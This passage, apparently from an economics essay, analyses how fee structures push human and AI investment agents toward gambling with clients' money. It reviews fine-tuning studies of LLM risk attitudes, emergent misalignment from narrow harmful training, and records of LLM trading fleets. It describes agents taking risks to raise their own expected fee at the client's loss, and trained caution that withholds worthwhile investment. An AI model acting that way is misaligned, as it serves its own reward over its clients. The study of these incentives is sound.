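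An agent with moderate concern for the client can also refuse small gambles but accept large ones. When the client pays the 20% fee, an agent with λ = 0.3 refuses Risky but would accept an even chance of ending at 160 or 40, which on average pays the agent 6 and leaves the client with 94. The agent puts less weight on its pay than before, but still some, so a wide enough spread can raise its expected fee enough to outweigh the client's loss. Someone who tested the agent only on Risky would wrongly conclude that the training had solved the problem.

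None of this applies to selection. Even if every candidate puts full weight on its client's results, the candidates may disagree about which gambles are good, so selection can still favour a gambler.

### Altruism and the response to incentives in people

The closest human precedent is an experiment in *Risking Other People's Money*, a 2013 working paper by Andersson, Holm and colleagues. The experiment used a large random sample instead of the usual group of students. Participants made risky decisions that affected others. Some had hedged pay, which shields the decision-maker from part of the risk others bear, and some competed in a tournament. A baseline condition had neither incentive.

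Participants responded strongly to both incentives, exposing other people to more risk than in the baseline. The increase was smaller among people with altruistic preferences and pro-social personality traits. This finding is about *d*, the extra risk that the incentives produced. Without the baseline, the study could have shown only that altruists took less risk overall.

*Risking Other People's Money*, the journal version by Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020), has a different emphasis. According to its abstract, people responded to the incentives "without much apparent concern for stakeholders", and it hardly takes "financial psychopaths" for such disregard to flourish. The subtitle now mentions personality traits instead of altruism. The two versions are consistent, since the later one still finds that personality traits reduce the response to the incentives and that social concerns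 diminish the disregard for others. But it gives less reason to hope that an ordinary person's goodwill will protect others.

The λ calculation suggests one way altruism could have a real effect even though the average response is strong. Each person switches to the safe option only when their concern for others passes some level. If only a minority pass that level, the average participant gambles with other people's money while the most altruistic do not. Andersson and colleagues do report that responses varied between people.

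The experimenters could assign incentives but not personalities. Altruistic people may also differ from others in their wealth, their understanding of the task or how much they value a small payment, and any of these could weaken their response. AI systems are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can copy a model and give only one copy pro-social training, so that training is the only difference between them.

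### Fine-tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) made that comparison in *AI as Decision-Maker*, but without varying the pay schedule. They first measured the risk attitudes of 50 language models, asking each question 100 times. The models ranged from very cautious to very bold. Models ranked as safer on a commercial leaderboard tended to be more cautious, but safety ranking accounted for only about 9% of the variation in risk ranking in the two tasks with reported figures.

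They then fine-tuned five models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The training data were 178 questions to an assistant, each with a good and a bad answer. For example, if a user asks how to make a bomb, the good answer is a refusal and the bad one gives instructions. The questions are split about equally among harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty.

Mistral changed the most. After training on all three qualities, its average answers were as follows:

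| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars staked on a gamble, out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Preference for a share index fund over government bonds, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Training on harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty alone was enough to make Mistral call itself risk averse every time it was asked. Some of the harmlessness questions contain the word "risk", which might have taught the model to avoid risk, but the helpfulness and honesty questions do not.

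The extra caution lowered expected returns. The gamble in the second task has a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake, so each dollar staked earns 15.5 cents on average. A risk-neutral investor would stake all $10. By staking $1.05 instead of $5.65, the trained model gives up about 71 cents on average but reduces the standard deviation of its result from $9.30 to $1.73. In the fund task, if the score represents the percentage in shares, the fall from 5.84 to 3.49 lowers the expected return from about 7.1% to 5.9% a year.

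This is a better test of excess caution than the one in the earlier version, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024). That version used a gamble with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. The average gain was zero, so an investor gave up nothing on average by refusing it. The earlier version also covered only 30 models and fine-tuned only Mistral. The direction of the result was the same in both versions.

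Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in the score on ethical questions lowers risk-taking by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. They ran 500 trials per model, but the estimate rests on only five changes in ethics scores, one for each model. Mistral, which had the largest gain in ethics score and one of the largest falls in risk-taking, strongly influences the estimate. GPT-4o barely changed on either measure. It already answered 92% to 98% of the ethical questions correctly before the extra training, as most current models probably would, so we can learn little from the experiment about what pro-social training has done to the models people use now.

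### Why the fall in investment is not moderation

In these tasks the money belongs to the model. One prompt begins, "You have an endowment of 10 dollars." The model receives the whole outcome, so its pay schedule is linear and convexity is zero before and after training. The fall in investment is an estimate of *c*, and the value of *d* does not affect the results.

The tasks also have no client, so Mistral cannot have staked less because it gave more weight to a client's result. The change looks more like a general shift towards caution, or towards cautious-sounding answers. Such a shift may not stop an agent from gambling for an option fee, as the case of the agent with logarithmic utility showed.

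One part of the study does measure how training changed a response, although the response was to an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues told each version of Mistral to be risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving before it made its choices:

| Task and version | Told risk averse | Told risk neutral | Told risk loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars staked, original | 1.78 | 7.16 | 8.16 |
| Dollars staked, harmlessness training | 0.10 | 4.39 | 9.00 |
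| Dollars staked, all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund score, original | 3.56 | 4.32 | 7.23 |
| Fund score, all three | 3.61 | 3.43 | 3.92 |

They conclude that the training creates a lasting caution that instructions cannot easily override. The figures support this for the model trained on all three qualities. It staked nothing even when told to love risk, and its fund score changed by no more than half a point between instructions.

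The model with harmlessness training alone is a counterexample, because it responded more strongly than the original to instructions about risk. Its stake rose by 8.90 between the risk-averse and risk-loving instructions, compared with 6.38 for the original. It staked less than the original when told to be risk averse or risk neutral, but more when told to be risk loving. If the same happened with fees, an agent that looked safer in an ordinary test of risk attitudes would be more sensitive to a badly designed contract.

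The model trained on all three qualities might well ignore a convex fee, just as it ignored the instructions. This should not reassure clients, since such an agent would respond less to pay only because it responded less to everything, and it would also ignore a client who had good reasons for wanting more risk. Unlike this model, most of the models in *PortBench* followed instructions about risk, so pro-social training at a commercial scale evidently does not have to make a model ignore them.

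### Cautious forecasts

Ouyang and colleagues argue that excess caution would also affect real financial work. They gave the Mistral models transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019. The models judged how each company planned to change its capital spending over the next year, and the researchers converted the answers into a score from −1 (substantial decrease) to 1 (substantial increase).

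The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 after harmlessness training and 0.001 after training on all three qualities. In a smaller test with 500 transcripts, all five models scored above zero before training and near zero afterwards, whether the prompt cast them as outside investors or as the company's managers. The researchers warn that firms relying on such models could invest far too little.

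An average near zero could also come from models failing to give an answer, because the scoring counts "no information is provided" as zero, the same as "no change". A model that had learned, perhaps from examples of honesty, to say it could not find an answer would score the same as one that predicted no change. Forecasting somebody else's spending is also not a choice between gambles. A forecast that is too low is a factual error, and the remedy is to correct the forecast rather than the model's attitude to risk.

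The study also finds that a little of this training improves forecasts but too much ruins them. In a regression that predicts companies' spending two quarters later, the coefficient on the model's score was 0.06 for the original model and 0.53 after honesty training, both statistically significant. After training on all three qualities, it was 0.30 and not significant. But the coefficient is the change in spending for each unit of the score, so a model whose scores vary less can have a larger coefficient without being more accurate. The R-squared was 0.873 with every model's score, which suggests that the other variables accounted for nearly all of the explained variation.

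### Other explanations for the extra caution

The ethics scores may partly reflect whether a model could answer the questions at all. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets about half of them right. The original Mistral scored 56% on harmlessness, 50% on helpfulness and 47% on honesty, about what a model would score if it had no ethical views or could not follow the format. After training, it scored between 95% and 100%. Some of that gain could come from learning to pick the expected kind of answer. Mistral's scores on broader intelligence tests changed little, from 29% to 25%, but those tests do not measure this skill.

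A learned habit of refusing could also explain the stakes of zero. Many harmless answers decline a request, and a model that has learned to decline may do the same with an investment question, where staking nothing is the closest thing to declining. Refusal explains the choice among six gambles less well, because no option there amounted to declining and the trained model averaged 2 on the scale, one step above the safest option.

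The tone of the training text could also matter. Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17% after training on all three qualities, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may have contributed to its caution. The other four models' sentiment scores hardly changed, so pessimism is a weaker explanation for any caution they showed.

More recent work by one of the three researchers makes tone a plausible alternative explanation. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented financial news or invented restaurant reviews, using only positive text for some copies and only negative text for others. Each copy then chose repeatedly between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either gains or loses $10. A good stock gains $10 three quarters of the time, and a bad one does so a quarter of the time. The model was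 not told which kind it had, but it saw the stock's result after every choice.

| Training text | Chose the stock after positive text | Chose the stock after negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 59% | 34% |
| Restaurant reviews | 51% | 42% |

Restaurant reviews contain no ethical lessons or investment information, yet their tone made a difference of 9 percentage points. Zheng found a similar pattern in some of the earlier study's tasks, including the one in which a model stakes part of an endowment. A shift in those tasks after fine-tuning therefore doesn't by itself show that ethical content caused it. The financial-news models rated headlines on a scale from −1 to 1, averaging 0.20 after positive text and −0.41 after negative text, so tone might also account for part of the fall in the spending forecasts.

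A separate result suggests how tone could influence choices. Zheng showed models an image unrelated to the investment and asked what it brought to mind. Models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones, although their estimates of the probability that the stock was good hardly changed. Asking an agent to estimate the odds, which helps reveal miscalculation, would therefore not have revealed this influence. The GPT-5 models were less affected than earlier ones.

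Taking less risk was reasonable in this game. The stock is worth more than the bond on average only if it has more than an 80% chance of being good. If good and bad stocks are equally common, that requires at least two more good results than bad ones, and a risk-neutral player would choose the stock in only about 21% of the rounds. All four fine-tuned models chose it too often, and those trained on negative text came closer to the best policy. Taking less risk lowers expected returns only when the gamble is worth taking, as it was in Mistral's staking task.

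Two studies from 2025 trained models in the opposite direction. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues) fine-tuned GPT-4o on economic choices in which the answer was always the riskier option. The examples never named this tendency, but the model later described its own attitude to risk with words such as "bold". *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful advice, including one of risky financial advice. The models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions on other subjects, in some cases about 40% of the time.

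Training these models on financial choices also changed how they treated people. In the work on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, models made different financial choices after being trained on how to treat people. Recklessness and disregard for others may appear together in the text that models learn from, so that training on one brings some of the other. If so, pro-social training could reduce both an agent's general appetite for risk and its willingness to pursue a fee at the client's expense. This is still a conjecture, because neither study included a fee that conflicted with a client's interest.

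### Measuring the response directly

Nobody appears to have varied the shape of a language model's pay, so no estimate of *d* exists. A researcher could estimate it with three versions of the same model: the original, one fine-tuned on pro-social examples, and one fine-tuned on equally many examples with a similar tone and format but no ethical content. Each version would manage a client's money under a plain share and under an option fee. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions would separate the effect of the ethical content from the other effects of fine-tuning. The experiment would need gambles of several sizes, because an agent with moderate concern for its client may refuse a small gamble and accept a large one.

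Such an experiment needs more data than one that measures only the level of risk. With 1,000 independent choices in each combination, about half of them risky, the effect of the fee on a single version has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two versions' responses has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the experiment could easily miss a 5-point difference. Asking the same models more questions would reduce this error, but it would not show whether repeating the training would produce the same result. The researcher would have to repeat the fine-tuning several times to find out, preferably on models from more than one developer.

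## Reward designs and limits that restrain gambling

No one has shown that training protects a client from a badly designed fee, so the client or developer may prefer to change the reward itself. They can also limit what the agent can do, whatever its reward.

### Symmetric fees

The simplest way to fix the option fee is to charge the agent for losses at the same rate it is paid for gains. If the fee is 20% of gains and losses, the agent earns 0.8 from Safe and an average of 0 from Risky, so a risk-neutral agent chooses Safe. As in the limited-liability example, this works only if the client can collect most of the 6 that the agent owes when Risky fails.

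A client who cannot collect that much could add a fixed fee of 6, so that Safe pays 6.8 and Risky pays 12 or nothing. The agent's incentive is the same, but the client is 6 worse off whatever happens. The agent's pay also still has a floor, which now starts at a final value of 70, so a large enough gamble can still pay the agent more than Safe. An even chance of 100 + *s* or 100 − *s* pays more than 6.8 on average once *s* exceeds 38.

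A client can also measure gains and losses against a benchmark portfolio instead of against 100. *Carrot and Stick* (Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, 2021) shows in a theoretical model that fees tied symmetrically to a suitable benchmark can steer a manager towards the client's preferred amount of risk. Suppose a risk-neutral client wants the improved Risky, which ends at 150 or 70, but the agent is very risk averse. If the fee is 20% of the difference between the agent's final value and that of the improved Risky, an agent that holds the improved Risky faces no risk. Holding Safe would bring the agent −9.2 or 6.8, so Safe is now the riskier choice for the agent.

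A benchmark has this effect only because the agent dislikes risk. Subtracting the same benchmark from every option doesn't change the order of their average rewards, so an agent trained to maximize its average score would make the same choice with or without it.

### Caps, deferral and clawback

A cap limits what the agent can earn from a good result. If the option fee cannot exceed 1.5, Risky pays 0.75 on average and Safe still pays 0.8, so the agent takes Safe. But the agent earns nothing extra for raising the fund above 107.5, so it has little reason to look for anything much better than Safe. A cap also does not stop an agent that has fallen behind from gambling. If the fund is at 80, an even chance of 110 or 30 still pays 0.75 on average, while playing safe pays nothing.

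Deferral means holding back the fee until later results are known. Suppose the client pays nothing until the end of the second year, and then pays 20% of the gain over both years. An agent that holds Safe twice earns 1.6. An agent that takes Risky in one year and Safe in the other earns 3.5 on average, because the fund ends at 135.2 half of the time. With yearly fees and a high-water mark, the best plan that started with Risky was worth 4.95, so deferral makes gambling less attractive, but the agent still earns more on average by gambling than by holding Safe.

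Clawback lets the client recover fees for gains that later vanish. In this example, it produces the same figures as deferral. An agent that earns 6 for a win in the first year and then loses the whole gain must return the 6. It never has to return more than it received, so its total pay still cannot fall below zero and the pay schedule still has a kink.

An AI agent has no money of its own to pay for a loss later, so these arrangements have to bind the company that supplies it. That company may have replaced the agent with a newer version by the time a loss appears.

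A training reward is different because it can be negative. A developer can score Risky's bad outcome at −6 even if nobody could pay such a loss. The developer can also run each simulation for ten years before scoring it, which does what deferral is meant to do. The benefit disappears if the developer clips large negative scores or records every bankruptcy as zero.

### Risk-adjusted pay and rare losses

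A client could also reward return relative to risk, for example with the Sharpe ratio. If Safe is the riskless asset, Risky's true Sharpe ratio is −4/30, or about −0.13, and an agent rewarded on that figure would avoid Risky. But a client sees a record of returns, not the true probabilities, so an agent can choose an investment whose record looks excellent until it fails.

Project Syndicate's *Hedge funds: the sting is in the tail* describes such a case. Oz, a fund manager with no talent for investment, puts his fund's $100 million in Treasury bills that yield 4%. He then sells 100 million options at ten cents each, which pay the buyer $1 if an event with a one in ten chance occurs within the year. He puts the $10 million from the sale in Treasury bills too, then sells another 10 million options and spends the $1 million on expenses.

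If the event does not occur, the fund ends the year at $114.4 million. If it does, Oz owes $110 million, which leaves the fund with $4.4 million. The average is $103.4 million, slightly less than the $104 million that Treasury bills alone would have produced.

Nine times out of ten, though, the client gets a return of 14.4%. If the events are independent, Oz has a 59% chance of doing this five years in a row. Five identical returns have a standard deviation of zero, so the measured Sharpe ratio is infinite, while the true ratio is about −0.02.

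Treasury bills at 4% are the same as Safe, so Oz's strategy can join the earlier comparison, with amounts in millions:

| Reward | Safe | Risky | Selling options | Choice of a risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of gains above 100 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 | Risky |
| The same, capped at 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.35 | Selling options |
| 20% of gains and losses | 0.8 | 0 | 0.68 | Safe |
| Log growth, as a training reward | 0.039 | −0.047 | −0.191 | Safe |

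The cap that stopped Risky makes selling options the best choice, because it penalises large gains and Oz's gains are moderate and frequent. Deferring his fee does little to deter him. If Oz repeats the strategy every year and collects 20% of the total gain after five years, he can expect 11.3, compared with 4.3 from Treasury bills. Treasury bills would pay him better only if the wait were longer than 30 years. The symmetric fee deters him only if he can pay 19.1 afterwards.

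Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, prove that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones from their returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks do not solve the problem unless the client can also see the manager's positions and strategies. According to Foster and Young, unskilled managers can still capture a substantial part of the fees meant for skilled ones even when the contract imposes outright penalties.

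*The Hedge Fund Game*, an earlier paper by the same economists, explains part of the reason. It shows that an unskilled trader can imitate a skilled one's returns for a long time without knowing how the skilled trader produces them. A trader making bets at fair odds can multiply a sum by *m* with probability 1/*m*. A manager who beats Treasury bills by 10% a year for five years ends with 1.61 times what the bills would have produced. Somebody with no skill could match that record with probability 1/1.61, or about 62%.

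Foster and Young require a pay scheme to screen out unskilled managers, which is more than a client worried about gambling needs. The symmetric fee removes the reason to gamble but doesn't screen anyone out, because an unskilled manager who holds Treasury bills still collects 0.8.

Requiring managers to put up their own money may help, but Young and Foster (2008) found that neither an equity stake nor penalties for poor performance fully correct the problem. He, Hu and Kou (2015), cited in *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2018), reached a more hopeful conclusion about a scheme in which managers deposit money to cover losses and the fund closes once its losses reach a set limit. A closing rule would do little about Oz, however, if the event took his fund from above 100 to 4.4 before anyone could act.

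The table's last row assumes that the developer's simulation includes the event. If the developer trains an agent on five real years in which the event never happened, selling options earns log growth of 0.135 a year and Safe earns 0.039. Training then favours selling options, and allowing negative scores makes no difference because no run loses money. The developer has to add crashes that the data lack. An AI agent should be easier to check than Oz in one respect, because its operator can log every position and run a copy of the agent through an invented crash.

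### Contracts for an agent that can add risk

Clients accept convex pay because it motivates managers to work. *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) shows that this advantage disappears if the agent can freely add gambles. In the model, the agent works, privately sees an intermediate result, and can then take any bet that leaves the average result unchanged. The principal sees only the final result, and the agent's liability is limited.

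Suppose a fund's final value can range from 0 to 200, and the agent managing it earns a fee of 20% of gains above 100. The agent has brought the fund to 104 and can take a fair bet with a 52% chance of 200 and a 48% chance of 0. Its fee is then either 20 or nothing, which averages 10.4. The same kind of bet pays the agent an average of 10 from 100 and 12 from 120. With such a bet, the agent can expect a fee of exactly 10% of the fund's intermediate value, whatever that value is.

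The client therefore pays as much on average as it would with a plain 10% share, but also gets an enormous gamble. The plain share would give the agent the same reason to work without giving it a reason to bet.

The general argument uses the concave envelope from the fund manager's problem. An agent that gambles wherever its utility is convex in the result raises its average utility to the envelope. In the 2018 working paper, Barron and colleagues prove that the principal does at least as well by offering the envelope directly, and does better if either side is strictly risk averse. The search for the best contract can therefore exclude any contract that makes the agent's utility convex over some range of results.

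For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, the best contract makes pay rise linearly with results. The agent's ability to gamble rules out a convex contract, which would otherwise be the cheapest way to motivate someone who cannot pay a fine, because it concentrates pay on the best results. For any concave contract, there is a linear one that motivates the agent better and leaves the principal with less risk. For a risk-averse agent, the best contract may make the agent's utility linear over poor results and concave over good ones.

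These conclusions depend on gambling being free for the agent. If the agent bears a cost that rises with the variance it adds, the best contract for risk-neutral parties curves slightly upwards, though not enough to make a gamble worthwhile. As the cost falls to zero, the contract approaches a straight line. An agent that can trade options cheaply in a large market can gamble almost for free, but a loan officer who can only accept or reject applications may not be able to.

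Only part of this applies to training. A developer can assign negative scores, and high scores cost the developer no money, so limited liability is no reason to choose a linear reward over a concave one such as log growth. But a convex stretch in a training reward encourages gambling just as one in a fee does, because the agent can raise its average score there by taking any fair bets the simulation offers.

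### Sharing a bonus among several agents

A client with several agents must also decide how to divide new money among them. Lagziel and Lehrer give an example in which an investor promises additional funds to whichever of two firms earns more over the year. Each firm can buy a bond that pays 5% for certain, or one that pays 5.1% with a 60% chance and otherwise nothing. The second bond averages only 3.06%, but both firms buy it, even though they care about their earnings as well as the new funds. A firm with the risky bond beats a rival with the certain one 60% of the time, by a tenth of a percentage point.

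The alternative they propose gives each of *k* firms an equal share of the bonus, adjusted in proportion to how far its earnings *r* differ from the others':

1/*k* + Σⱼ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) / (2*k*(*k* − 1)*M*),

where *M* is the largest result, positive or negative, that the available investments can produce. For two agents choosing between Safe and Risky, *M* is 130, and an agent's share is one half plus the difference in final values divided by 520. With a bonus of 10, two agents that hold Safe get 5 each. An agent that switches to Risky gets 5.5 or 4.35, an average of 4.92, so it stays with Safe.

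Lagziel and Lehrer prove that under this rule, which makes each agent's share linear in its earnings, each agent does best by choosing the investment with the highest average earnings, whatever the others do. The rule should also help when the agents don't know about it. Always backing last year's winner favours volatile strategies, but under the linear rule a volatile strategy gets no more money on average than a steady one with the same average earnings.

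The incentive is weak, however. The agent loses only 0.08 out of 10 by choosing Risky, because the shares have to stay between zero and one even for the most extreme results. The client also has to know the range of possible results in advance.

Their second theorem shows that other formulas share this weakness. With two firms, every rule for dividing a fixed bonus fails in some market unless it ignores results altogether. (For three or more firms, they prove a similar result under a stronger definition of success.) Suppose a rule favours the firm that finishes slightly ahead, and one investment nearly always finishes slightly behind but very rarely returns so much that its average is the highest. A firm that buys it will nearly always get the smaller share, and even in the rare year when the investment pays off, the firm can't win more than the whole bonus, so it will buy something else.

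The theorem concerns a fixed pot of rewards. It does not apply when each agent receives a plain percentage of its own result, losses included, because that reward has no upper limit. The positive result also assumes that the client cares only about the average.

### Fine-tuning a model to a chosen attitude to risk

A principal can also leave the reward alone and try to give the agent a suitable attitude to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports an attempt to do this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The target was the utility function

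*V* = *μ* − β(*μ*² + σ²),

where *μ* is a portfolio's average annual return and σ its standard deviation, both in percent. Here a positive β means risk aversion, unlike the β in the learning rules described earlier.

The model chose between two portfolios by answering with a single letter. A language model computes a score for each possible answer, and the difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other. The researchers trained the model until the difference between its scores for A and B was proportional to the difference in *V*. They added penalties for favouring whichever portfolio came first, for answering with anything except a listed letter, and for changing the odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appeared.

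They chose two targets, a nearly risk-neutral β of 0.0001 and a more cautious 0.0045. On portfolios outside the training data, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.004560. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017), the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The differences are still small in practice.

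The two targets would lead to different choices for a client. Safe returns 4% on average with a standard deviation of zero, while the improved Risky returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 40%. The improved Risky scores higher under the formula when β is below about 0.0036, so the first model should choose it and the second should choose Safe. This is an extrapolation, because the main training grid contained no portfolio with a standard deviation below 10%.

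Before training, the model's β was about 0.009. Training toward either target therefore made a cautious model bolder, and the experiment did not test whether the method can make a bold model cautious, which is what a client worried about gambling would need. The utility function also uses only the average and the standard deviation, so it gives Oz's strategy the same value as a symmetric gamble with the same average and standard deviation.

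The researchers did not offer the model a fee, so the test cannot show whether the new attitude would last if they did. An agent trained to be cautious about a portfolio might still pursue a bonus described in its instructions. The model also gave one-letter answers without reasoning, whereas an investment agent reasons at length and makes a series of trades. The researchers leave open whether such preferences persist when a model deliberates.

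### Limits on position size and leverage

A limit on the agent's choices applies whatever the agent wants. If the client allows at most 20% of the money in Risky, and the agent puts in the full 20% and keeps the rest in Safe, the fund ends at 109.2 or 97.2. Under the option fee, this mixture pays the agent 0.92 on average, so the agent still prefers it to Safe, but the client's average before fees falls by 0.8 instead of 4.

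A tighter limit also removes the incentive to gamble. If the agent can put no more than 15% in Risky, the bad outcome is only just below 100, so the client has little loss to absorb. The mixture pays the agent 0.79, less than the 0.8 from Safe, so even an agent that cares only about its fee chooses Safe.

The same limit would also keep a risk-neutral client from putting more than 15% in the improved Risky, reducing the best available average from 110 to 104.9. A limit also works only if it restricts the right quantity. Oz put all his clients' money in Treasury bills, so a limit on the fund's maximum possible loss would have stopped him, but a limit on the amount invested in risky assets would not have.

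A limit on leverage, the ratio of an agent's position to the money behind it, needs a similar adjustment. At five times leverage, a price move of 20% against the agent wipes out its stake. Such a move is more likely in a volatile market, so a fixed limit permits far more risk there than in a calm one. To keep the risk constant, the limit has to fall as volatility rises.

How a system enforces a limit also matters. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading platform where software outside the model rejected any trade above a maximum size, which users could set from 5% to 100%. The agent could swap approved tokens but could not withdraw money or change its own settings. The platform also had five sliders, but these changed only the text that the model read. In tests before launch, wording with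 soft numerical targets made agents on the highest activity setting trade less than those on the middle one.

### The record of two trading fleets

The same group's later paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, gives the largest record of how such settings affect risk. It covers two fleets of agents. The first had 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second had 500 to 599 agents from June to August, most of them trading with pretend money at live prices. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money.

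The main results on risk come from 6,400 closed positions in the second fleet, which the researchers divided into six groups by how volatile the market had been over the previous 24 hours:

| Market | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Forced closures | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5.0 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Wildest sixth | 1.75% | 5.0 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

A position is forcibly closed, or liquidated, when losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. With leverage of 5, a typical hourly move changed the agent's stake by about 1.5% in the calmest markets and 8.8% in the most volatile. To keep their risk the same, the agents would have had to cut leverage to about 0.9 in the most volatile markets. Instead, they took larger positions there, with a median of $5,000 compared with $3,500 in the calmest.

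Liquidations made up 3.2% of positions but 74% of gross losses. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed recent price movements and had the highest trading-frequency setting, a group that held 11% of positions. Agents with the same strategy but a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. The researchers conclude that users create this risk when they set up an agent. But users chose their own settings, and those who chose the most frequent trading may have differed in other ways.

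The paper's data better fit the claim that users' settings and instructions shaped risk more than the agent's reading of the market did. Its broader claim, that settings determined behaviour more than anything in the written strategies, is too strong for the data. Moving the five-level risk slider from lowest to highest raised leverage by only 1.7 (0.425 per step). When users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. In the second fleet, written instructions also often overrode the frequency slider.

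Even this is weak evidence of how much the choice of model matters, since 86 of the 91 agents active on one day in July used the same model. The researchers did test three leading models on 416 recorded situations and found no measurable difference in decision quality, but the test measured simulated returns rather than attitudes to risk.

The researchers built and operate both platforms and are developing the kind of tools their conclusions recommend. Outsiders cannot inspect the second fleet's raw records. However, the paper includes results that reflect poorly on the product. The second fleet lost about $217,000, mostly pretend money, and only 41% of its completed trades made a profit, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders. The researchers also retracted three earlier findings. Real losses would probably have been worse, because the simulated accounts always traded at the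 current market price, paid no financing costs, and liquidated positions later than a real exchange would.

Asking the agents to think about the danger did not appear to help. In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, they stated how far the price was from forcing a liquidation, but they chose the same position sizes as in turns without such a statement. Positions with the statement ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. The researchers suggest that agents mention the distance when they are already trading aggressively, so the comparison does not show that calculating it caused more liquidations.

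Automatically closing each position once it had lost 2% or gained 4% improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position (95% interval 0.21 to 0.57) compared with the agents' own exits. About 60% of the improvement came from positions that would otherwise have ended in liquidation. The rule did not make the fleet profitable. It also works only if the exit order is in place, and during one 48-hour period a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without one. The researchers propose that the platform open a position and place its exit order in a single step.
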